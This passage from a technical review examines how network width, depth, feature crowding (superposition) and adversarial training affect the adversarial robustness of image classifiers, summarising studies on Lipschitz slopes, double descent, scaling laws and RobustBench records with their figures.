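Stevinson and colleagues built a task that let them control crowding directly. Each of k classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses all the inputs into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ and computes a score for each class c by projecting the result onto a direction w_c. Because the correct answer follows an exact rule, they could check that a perturbation had not changed it.

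To make class t overtake class s, the best perturbation under an L2 budget is

δ proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The difference w_t − w_s is the direction in the compressed layer that raises the score of t relative to that of s, and multiplying by Wₑᵀ converts it into changes to the inputs. An input that belongs to neither class will also change if its direction in that layer overlaps with w_t − w_s.

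Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations as the formula predicted. The cosine between the predicted and found perturbations was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a cosine of zero with the predicted perturbation. The two larger cases gave the same values when the researchers added a ReLU and a bias to the output. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a good attack should find the predicted direction in any linear network, crowded or not. The formula is the one for a linear score under an L2 budget, applied to the gap between two classes.

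The controls say more about superposition. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack: whenever the answer changed, the correct answer had changed as well. In another test, the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes at two widths and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

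| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

This table considerably weakens the objection about the number of features. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. The more robust network had more features, so crowding matters separately from the number of features. At equal crowding, the wider network also did better, except with one class per dimension.

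The same geometry can explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a layer together doesn't change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same too. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on seven classes in two dimensions and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations placed all the classes in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

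### Widening one layer in an image network

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a layer just before the class scores and varied its width from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number. For classes that an attack did not target, they compared the actual shifts in score with the shifts predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the width rose from 20 to 100.

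Some of the correlation in the narrowest layers arises because they have so few dimensions. If ten class directions are spread evenly around a plane, even a random movement that favours the target class over the original one gives an average correlation of roughly 0.6. The measured 0.89 is well above that, so attacks on the narrow networks do follow the overlaps, but this doesn't show that the overlaps are why the attacks succeed.

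A separate test suggests they are not the main reason. It compared accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and images attacked with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The last column is calculated from the clean and attacked accuracies.

| Width of the layer | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
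| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |

Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a symptom of low capacity, because a shortage of capacity should have reduced accuracy on corrupted and attacked images alike. But the table also fits poorly with the view that crowding causes the vulnerability. As the layer widened, the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Attacks on images that the network had first classified correctly succeeded slightly more often at the larger widths.

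Accuracy on the corrupted images rose by 27 points. This result is misleading for anyone hoping that a wider model will be safer, because without a worst-case attack it would look like a large gain in robustness. However, the experiment widened only one layer. Features may still have overlapped in the twelve transformer layers before it, where the width stayed at 384, so the experiment does not show what widening the whole network would do.

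A layer can also have more dimensions than the trained network uses, and the almost unused ones do not relieve crowding. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without the inserted layer and varied weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual score changes rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

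### Whether extra width separates features

A wider layer can hold the same features further apart, or it can hold more features at the same density. The consequences are easy to calculate for evenly spread features that each have their own input. The table gives the sensitivity of one reading relative to a layer without overlap, assuming that all the overlaps are of equal size:

| Layer | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
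|---|---|---|
| 100 features in 20 dimensions | 2.2 | 21 |
| 100 features in 40 dimensions | 1.6 | 13 |
| 200 features in 40 dimensions | 2.2 | 29 |

Doubling the width while keeping the same features reduces sensitivity under both the L2 and L-infinity budgets. If the number of features also doubles, L2 sensitivity returns to its original level, but L-infinity sensitivity rises above its original level because the attacker can change twice as many inputs. This increase may not apply to image networks, whose inputs have a fixed number of pixels.

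In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as far more features were available than dimensions. The features therefore stayed as crowded as before. Crowding would ease only once the network ran out of useful features to learn. Elhage and colleagues left open whether this happens in real networks as they grow.

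Language models provide evidence for separation, but only for one kind of feature. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its output layer has a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between these directions in four families of models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. This is close to the best that geometry permits. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

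√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

With 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 0.031 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,000, so wider models do place their output tokens farther apart. But the vocabulary is fixed before training, whereas the model can represent more concepts inside the network as it gets wider. We can't tell from the output layer whether it does.

Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to represent more features, because general text contains many rare but useful concepts. They point out that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models. This is indirect evidence, since a larger dictionary can also split one feature into several finer ones. Bereska and colleagues saw such splitting in a small network. With a weak penalty on activity, the feature count kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, even though the task had a limited number of meaningful features.

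Comparing networks of different shapes is another way to test this view. If narrow layers are more crowded and crowding causes fragility, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters, but Huang and colleagues (2022) found the opposite. This result could still fit the superposition view if a deep network divides its features among more layers, so that no single layer is more crowded. But if each layer has to carry the same information about the image, a narrower layer must pack it more densely. Without measurements of how much features overlap in both kinds of network, the result mainly shows that layer width alone is a poor guide to robustness.

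Bereska and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of width directly. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at widths from a quarter to twice the standard. Adversarial training barely changed the number of effective features in the narrowest networks and greatly increased it in the widest. At standard width, the number increased up to fourfold in the later layers and fell by up to half in the early layers. Adversarial training therefore added features when these networks had room for them. However, each comparison was between two networks of the same width, so the experiment does not establish whether the number of features per dimension rises or falls as a network gets wider.

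## Whether larger image networks are less sensitive after ordinary training

In most measurements of image networks trained without any defence, wider networks are less sensitive. Once a network is large enough to fit its training data, widening it tends to reduce its slope. But the reduction is small compared with how fragile these networks are, and large ones still fail almost completely at the usual perturbation budgets.

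### Three estimates of slope

Since the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is out of reach, researchers use substitutes. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked three of them under L2 distance:

- an upper bound, which multiplies together a bound for each layer, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet
- a lower bound, which is the steepest slope at any training image
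- the average slope over the training images

The slope at an image is the operator norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest change in the outputs per unit of input change in any direction.

In a toy problem with two input dimensions and 45 training points, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389. A dense search of the whole input region found a maximum of 144, close to the lower bound. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the upper bound is useless as an estimate. The lower bound could also be far off if the network were much steeper between the images than at them. To check this, Khromov and Singh measured the slope at blends of the 1,000 ImageNet images where a ResNet-18 was steepest. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two.

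### Slope against width

Khromov and Singh trained small convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 until the weights had almost stopped changing. They then attacked each training image with an L2 budget of 0.5 and recorded how far the outputs moved per unit of perturbation. The last column gives the largest value over the training set, which directly measures adversarial sensitivity. The figures come from one training run per width.

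| Width | Parameters | Steepest slope at a training image | Largest output change per unit of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 | 118 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 | 507 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 | 601 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 | 141 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 | 103 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 | 87 |

The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit all its training data. For this loss, Khromov and Singh put the threshold at roughly one parameter per training example, or 50,000 parameters here. Smaller networks are flatter because they fail to fit many of the examples. Networks just large enough to fit everything are the steepest, and wider ones fit the same data more smoothly. Test error often rises and falls in the same way, a pattern researchers call double descent.

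How much width seems to help depends on the starting width. The steepest slope fell sevenfold between widths 10 and 40, but the network of width 40 was only 28% less steep than the one of width 5. From width 20 to width 40, the slope fell roughly as the parameter count to the power −0.35. This decline is slower than that of the lower bound in the law of robustness, which falls as the parameter count to the power −0.5, so it is consistent with the law.

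Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same rise and fall. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s at widths from 1 to 64, up to 11 million parameters, and averaged the slope over the training images. The average peaked near the threshold, which was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets when a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels were random. It also peaked there on test images and on random noise, so the pattern is not limited to the training images.

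All three estimates rose and fell together in Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. They diverged in fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small set of synthetic digits with 40 numbers per example, where the upper bound started rising again at large widths. Because upper bounds are so loose, this rise is weak evidence of greater sensitivity.

The peak may partly reflect the scale of the scores rather than greater sensitivity to attack. Networks near the threshold need the longest training to fit their data, and the usual classification loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. A steeper network might therefore simply have larger margins. Khromov and Singh also trained networks with squared error, which sets the target outputs at 0 and 1 and so removes most of the pressure towards larger scores. Those networks showed a peak too, so scale is unlikely to be the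 whole explanation. But neither study divided slopes by margins, which is needed to predict how many answers an attacker can change.

The threshold also depends on the size of the dataset. Standard ImageNet networks are well above it, with tens of millions of parameters for about 1.2 million images. A network with a billion parameters trained on several billion images is below it, by the rule of one parameter per example. We can't infer from these experiments whether widening such a network would make it flatter or steeper.

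### Why wide networks might end up flatter

Gamba and colleagues connect a network's sensitivity to its input with its sensitivity to its own weights. The first layer receives the image x only through the product W₁x, where W₁ is the layer's weight matrix. A small change to x therefore has the same effect as a suitable small change to W₁. For a single output, this gives:

length of input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) × length of weight gradient

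If training ends at weights where small changes barely affect the output, the output cannot depend strongly on the input either, provided W₁ is not too large. Gamba and colleagues measured the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights and found that it peaked at about the same widths as the slope. The inequality does not explain why training leads wide networks to flatter regions of the loss.

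They also found that networks near the threshold moved furthest from their starting weights, in almost every layer of the convolutional networks and most layers of the ResNets. Wide networks fitted the data in fewer passes, and their slopes then levelled off, while the slopes of networks near the threshold kept rising. This agrees with a conjecture by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, that a small network has few ways to fit its data and must take extreme weights, whereas a large one has many solutions, including smooth ones.

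Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks, with widths from 1 to 65,536 and depths from 2 to 65. Among those that fitted their training images perfectly, networks with a smaller average gradient norm generally had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They remark that large networks tend to be less sensitive but give no rate at which sensitivity falls with size. The link to size is secondary to their main result, which relates sensitivity to accuracy on new images.

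Novak and colleagues took the gradient of the class probabilities, which depends on the network's confidence as well as on the slope of its scores. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score gap. If two networks have equally steep score gaps but one is 90% confident and the other 99.99%, the second has a probability gradient 900 times smaller. The smaller gradient does not hinder an attacker who works with the scores directly. Novak and colleagues also saw misclassified images with gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

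### What averaging hides

Novak and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It gives the typical effect of a random perturbation. If the perturbation has length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, then for a small enough ε:

typical change in output = ε × (Frobenius norm)/√d

The worst-case change is ε times the operator norm. With K outputs, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and √K times the operator norm, so multiple outputs can narrow the √d gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the worst-case effect is 18 to 55 times the random one.

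Averaging over directions does limited harm to comparisons of networks' worst-case L2 slopes. The factor √d is the same for every network with the same input dimension, so ranking networks by Frobenius norm can give a different order only for networks whose norms are within a factor of √K of each other. The ranking is much less reliable under an L-infinity budget, because gradients with the same L2 norm can have L1 norms that differ by a factor of up to √d.

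Averaging the slope over images loses more information. If the slope is 1 at 99% of images and 100 at the rest, the average is about 2, which gives little sign of the steep images. The average also leaves out the margin at each image, so it can't show whether the steep images are the ones close to a boundary.

A network's sensitivity can also change away from the training images. Novak and colleagues followed the gradient of a 20-layer digit classifier along a path through three training images. The gradient was small near each image and larger in between, especially between digits of different classes, where an attacker would want to go. Khromov and Singh found a smaller effect within the reach of an attack. When they recomputed the steepest slope at attacked CIFAR-10 images, it changed by no more than 6% at any width. They compared only the steepest point in each training set, so slopes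 at more typical images may have risen.

### Depth and initialization

Theory for networks of different shapes also concerns averages. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied the average change in output over inputs, random directions and random starting weights, using the gradient at each input. Most of their results assume lazy training, where the weights barely move, as in the neural tangent kernel regime. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, and the starting weights known as He initialization, they proved that

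average change per unit of ε ≤ about √(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

The first term grows with width at first, then shrinks toward zero as its exponential factor dominates. It peaks at a width of m = L³/2, which is 32 units per layer for four layers and 500 for ten. With four layers, 784 inputs and ten outputs, the expression falls from 1.1 at width 32 to 0.11 at width 1,024, ignoring constants. Earlier bounds, including one by Wu and colleagues, kept growing with the square root of the width.

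Zhu and colleagues' experiments support the claim that sensitivity eventually falls with width, which their falling upper bound alone does not prove. They trained fully connected networks of two to ten layers on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, and at every depth the measured average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. The peak in their bound depends on depth but not on the number of training examples, so it is not obviously the same as the peak at the interpolation threshold.

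Deeper networks were more sensitive with He initialization, but with LeCun initialization they were less sensitive, both in theory and in the experiments. LeCun initialization draws the starting weights with half the variance, which multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(L−2).

This advantage is at least partly a matter of scale. Zhu and colleagues' networks have no bias terms, so dividing every layer's weights by √2 divides all the outputs by the same constant and leaves every answer unchanged. Scaling down a network with He weights in this way gives one with LeCun weights, so the two are equally easy to fool at the start of training, even though the LeCun network has a much smaller gradient. Training can later make one easier to fool than the other, but the average change in output does not show whether it has, because it ignores the margin. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with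 LeCun weights are hard to train, since the signal fades from layer to layer.

For networks whose weights move a long way, they proved that width helps, but the proof covers only two-layer networks with very small starting weights, early in training. The outputs of such a network are still tiny at that stage, so one would expect a low gradient anyway.

Khromov and Singh's measurements show how misleading the starting point can be. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D and fitted a power law from two layers upwards:

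| Estimate | Exponent of depth before training | Exponent of depth after training |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Lower bound | −2.52 | 2.03 |
| Average | −2.84 | 1.19 |

Before training, deeper networks had gentler slopes at the data. After training they had steeper ones, and doubling the depth multiplied the average slope by 2.3, the lower bound by 4 and the upper bound by 10. Each factor is based on four depths in small networks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Since adding layers also adds parameters, a network with more parameters can be steeper if the extra parameters come from depth.

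### Attacks on networks of different sizes

How easily a perturbation changes a network's prediction depends on both the slope of its output and its margin, and an attack tests the two together. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work that disagreed about the effect of size, and suspected that weak attacks had made larger networks look more robust than they were. They trained ten sizes each of a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST, and ten sizes of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They attacked every network with projected gradient descent under L2 limits on the perturbation, and then with AutoAttack.

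Larger networks made fewer errors under both attacks in all three families. This held even where extra parameters had stopped improving accuracy on clean images, so better classification alone does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues also ran six automatic checks for failed attacks, and none detected a failure, so faulty attacks are unlikely to have produced the trend. However, the networks were trained on only 3,000 MNIST images or 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the CIFAR-10 perturbations were limited to a length of 0.30. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations almost six times as long.

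At that larger budget, ordinarily trained networks have little robustness, even when they are large. Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a version ten times as wide. Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0.8% for the narrow network and 3.5% for the wide one.

Comparisons of pretrained networks show less benefit from size. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet models and measured how large a perturbation each attack needed. Smaller perturbations tended to be enough for more accurate models, and the required size fell linearly with the logarithm of the classification error. The type of architecture mattered more than the number of parameters. Within a family of similar networks, greater depth slightly increased the L-infinity perturbation needed. This seems to conflict with the steeper slopes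 that Khromov and Singh measured in deeper networks, but their networks were tiny and fully connected, and margins may also have grown with depth.

Su and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Chen and colleagues because published ImageNet models differ in more than size. They also vary in layer types, normalization and training recipes, and newer designs are often more accurate without being larger. Chen and colleagues widened one design and kept the data and training fixed. Their comparison is the better guide to the effect of size alone, but it covers much smaller networks.

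The same problem affects Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that attack success fell 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Their models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, by supervised and self-supervised methods, so size was far from the only difference. Since their attacks did not search for the worst case either, the finding can't be used to predict how well a larger model would resist a gradient attack.

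### Input dimension and batch normalization

Some of the apparent effect of network size may come from image size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) proved that for many standard designs, the L1 norm of the input gradient at the start of training grows as the square root of the input dimension, whatever the network's layout.

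Designers usually choose starting weights that keep a unit's total input at a steady size, so each of its d incoming weights has a typical size of 1/√d. Each coordinate of the input gradient is then also of order 1/√d. The gradient's L2 norm therefore does not depend on d, but its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, grows as d × 1/√d = √d. The later layers follow the same rule, so their widths cancel out. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. By this argument, an untrained ImageNet network is about seven times as sensitive as an untrained CIFAR-10 network under the same L-infinity budget, and no more sensitive under the same L2 budget.

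Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still increased with image size after training, though less so with stronger regularization (penalties that keep a network simple). In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found that replacing batch normalization with weight decay eliminated the relation between input dimension and vulnerability. Trained networks therefore need not become more vulnerable as input dimension increases, even if the calculation for untrained ones is correct.

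Batch normalization rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread over a batch of training examples. If the input has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch, dividing by 0.1 makes any change in it ten times as large, including a change caused by an attacker's perturbation. Galloway and colleagues reported that batch normalization lowered accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and common corruptions by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets.

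In the experiments on width, Gamba and colleagues left out batch normalization and weight decay to isolate the effect of size, and Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks had neither, although most image networks in use have some form of both. In a ResNet-20 with batch normalization, Khromov and Singh found that stronger weight decay lowered the steepest slope, as did dropout, which switches off random units during training. The training algorithm also mattered. A fully connected network trained with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, ended up far steeper than an identical one trained with plain gradient descent.

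## Whether size helps when networks are trained against attacks

Adversarial training makes robustness part of what a network has to learn, so extra capacity could improve robustness more than it does after ordinary training. Larger image networks trained this way usually score higher under attack, but the gain is often small, and some large networks do worse than much smaller ones.

### The argument from complicated boundaries

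Mądry and colleagues gave the usual explanation of why size should help. Ordinary training only has to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, but adversarial training has to do this for the whole region within the budget around each image, which may take a more complicated boundary.

With two inputs and an L-infinity budget, the region of allowed perturbations around each example is a square. Suppose two examples of one class lie at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and an example of the other class lies at (1, 0.8). A horizontal line at height 0.9 separates them. With a budget of 0.3, the squares around the first two examples reach down to 0.7, and the square around the third reaches up to 1.1. No straight line can pass below the two outer squares and above the middle one, so the boundary has to bend. The example shows that a robust boundary can need more capacity,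 but not how much more.

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny digit classifier and kept doubling its size. When they trained the smallest networks on iterated attacks, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training on the same digits produced accurate classifiers. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacked images. Training may have failed to find an accurate and robust network of the smallest size, so the result does not prove that none exists.

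*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported a similar trend on ImageNet, for models from half to twice the normal size. Without adversarial training, models of an intermediate size were the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks increased with size over the whole range. The trend had exceptions against iterated attacks, which are the better test because a network can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that a one-step attack produces.

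### Wider networks need stronger regularization

Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of width depends on a setting that researchers often tuned on small networks and then reused on large ones. Their training minimises

clean loss + λ × (worst loss within the budget − clean loss)

The second term is large when a perturbation can raise the loss a lot, and λ sets its weight. Setting λ = 1 gives the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the experiments used a variant called TRADES, whose second term measures how far an attack can shift the predicted probabilities.

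They also measured perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted class does not change under attack. They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10. A single factor controls the width of these image networks. The table gives results for networks trained with TRADES and attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at the 8/255 budget. The last three rows use the best of six λ values for each row's width.

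| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, doubling the width from 5 to 10 raised clean accuracy by half a point and lowered stability by one point. Robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. With the best λ for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Stability was then about 72% at all three widths, so the benefit of width was higher clean accuracy.

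The choice of λ matters even more in Mądry and colleagues' form of training. The network of width 10 was 2.1 points more robust than the network of width 1 at λ = 1, and 8.3 points more robust at λ = 2. An experimenter who tested only λ = 1 would have concluded that a roughly hundredfold increase in parameters barely improved robustness.

Searching for the best λ on a wide network takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues automated the search. They tuned λ on a narrow network and recorded the ratio of the clean loss to the second term at the end of training. While training a wide network, they raised λ when the ratio was too low and reduced it when too high. At width 10, this method settled on λ = 16.4 and gave a robust accuracy of 56.5%, which matched the manual search in about a quarter of the computing time. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the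 original TRADES network of the same shape.

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steeper slopes. Throughout training, the largest loss gradient they found near the images was generally greater in wider networks. Their supporting theorem gives only an upper bound, for weights close to their starting values. After ordinary training, by contrast, slopes became gentler with width in networks large enough to fit their data. One possible reason is that fitting every attacked image takes far more capacity than fitting every clean one. The adversarially trained networks may therefore still be in the range where slopes get steeper with width, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

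### Where the parameters go

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied which parts of a network benefit from extra capacity. A standard 34-layer WideResNet has three stages of five blocks each, with two layers per block. The last stage has the most channels (each the output of one filter) and most of the parameters.

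They adversarially trained 125 versions on CIFAR-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage and the same width factor of 10. The standard network had 46 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 51.4%, ranking 45th. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and scored 54.0% with 22 million parameters. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points depending on where the blocks were, and some of these networks had higher robust accuracy than others with more than 80 million.

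Next they kept the standard depth and narrowed one stage at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages generally reduced robustness. Narrowing the last stage increased it, up to a point:

| Width factor of the last stage | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2 million | 52.0% |
| 8 | 33.8 million | 52.6% |
| 6 | 24.1 million | 53.6% |
| 4 | 17.1 million | 54.3% |
| 2 | 12.7 million | 54.0% |

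Clean accuracy stayed close to 87%, so the gain came from stability. The last stage is still necessary, since removing it altogether left the network two points less robust than the standard one. Small differences in these results mean little, because scores varied between experiments. The standard network scored 51.4% in the depth experiment and 52.0% in the width experiment, and the version with a last-stage factor of 4 scored 55.0% in a later comparison.

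Huang and colleagues compared ways of dividing capacity among the stages of one design, so their study does not show that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. The 125 networks all had the same width factor, and the five best had between 13 and 19 blocks, compared with the standard 15. The study's width result is relevant to the superposition view because cutting the last stage's channels by 60% made the network more robust, even though it should have crowded that stage's features if they stayed the same. Huang and colleagues did not measure overlap between features, so the narrower stage may have represented fewer of them.

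They also scaled the best shape up and down. With 1.1 million parameters it scored 50.9%, and with 4.3 million it scored 54.1%, more than the standard network with 46 million. Going from 17 to 68 million parameters added only 0.4 points. They compared the largest version with a conventional network of almost the same size. After standard adversarial training, the reshaped network was 2.3 points more robust under projected gradient descent, but only 0.9 points more robust under AutoAttack. With three other training methods, the difference under AutoAttack was between 0.6 and 1.6 points.

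### Model size, data and data quality

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which limits what a comparison of network sizes can show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got round this with synthetic images from image generators. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network from 6 to 316 million parameters and the number of images from 5 to 100 million. They also varied image quality, measured by a statistical distance between synthetic and real images called FID, which is zero for a perfect match. For a given quality, they fitted the formula

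loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on image quality. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images.

Enlarging the network reduces only the first term. Once that term is small, further progress requires more or better images. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger network means fewer images. With good synthetic images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about three times as large and is trained on slightly more than three times as many images. A separate fit for the worst images gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27,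 which favours larger networks because adding poor images helps little.

By this standard, an earlier record network was too large. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% under AutoAttack with 267 million parameters. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%. With more compute, they set the record of 73.71%. They also calculated that a network half the optimal size could reach the same loss with about 10% more compute, so there is little reason to train the largest network the available compute allows.

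The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their record run took somewhat more than 10²¹. This estimate extends a curve fitted to one family of networks by about nine orders of magnitude, so it is much less certain than the comparison at equal compute.

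Human performance also gave Bartoldson and colleagues reason to expect a limit. Three of them tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some clearly showed a different one. By definition, the changes to the invalid images are not adversarial perturbations. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. Standard scores at the 8/255 budget may therefore understate how robust the best networks are.

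### Records since 2024

In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. A version of the same network ranked second, with an operation from *MeanSparse* (2024) added before each activation function. If a value is close to its channel's average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average, which blocks small changes. Robust accuracy seemed to rise to 75.28%, but it fell to 73.10% when attackers used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients.

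Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported a higher figure of 74.97% under AutoAttack. Their network, which the leaderboard did not list, is a large vision transformer trained partly on 50 million synthetic images and about the size of the 267-million-parameter WideResNet. On CIFAR-100, they reported 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the leading entry on RobustBench.

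Adversarial training on ImageNet reached a much larger scale when Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption, as represented by a fixed text encoder from an existing vision-language model. To save compute, they first trained on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller network, using small images in the first phase cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

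The billion-parameter network scored 71.0% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it also beat the previous records for networks trained that way by about 14 points under an L2 budget and 13 under an L1 budget. Robustness can therefore keep improving at this scale. The largest networks in earlier work had about 200 million parameters, but Wang and colleagues increased the data as well as the network's size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from size. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that minor design changes, such as processing the image with convolutional layers before the main network, had a large effect on robustness.

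### How the return to size depends on data, compute and regularization

Two groups of entries on RobustBench used synthetic CIFAR-10 images in training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained several networks with 1 million of these images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million. The amount of synthetic data is the same within each row of the table.

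| Synthetic images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | WideResNet, 70 layers, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |

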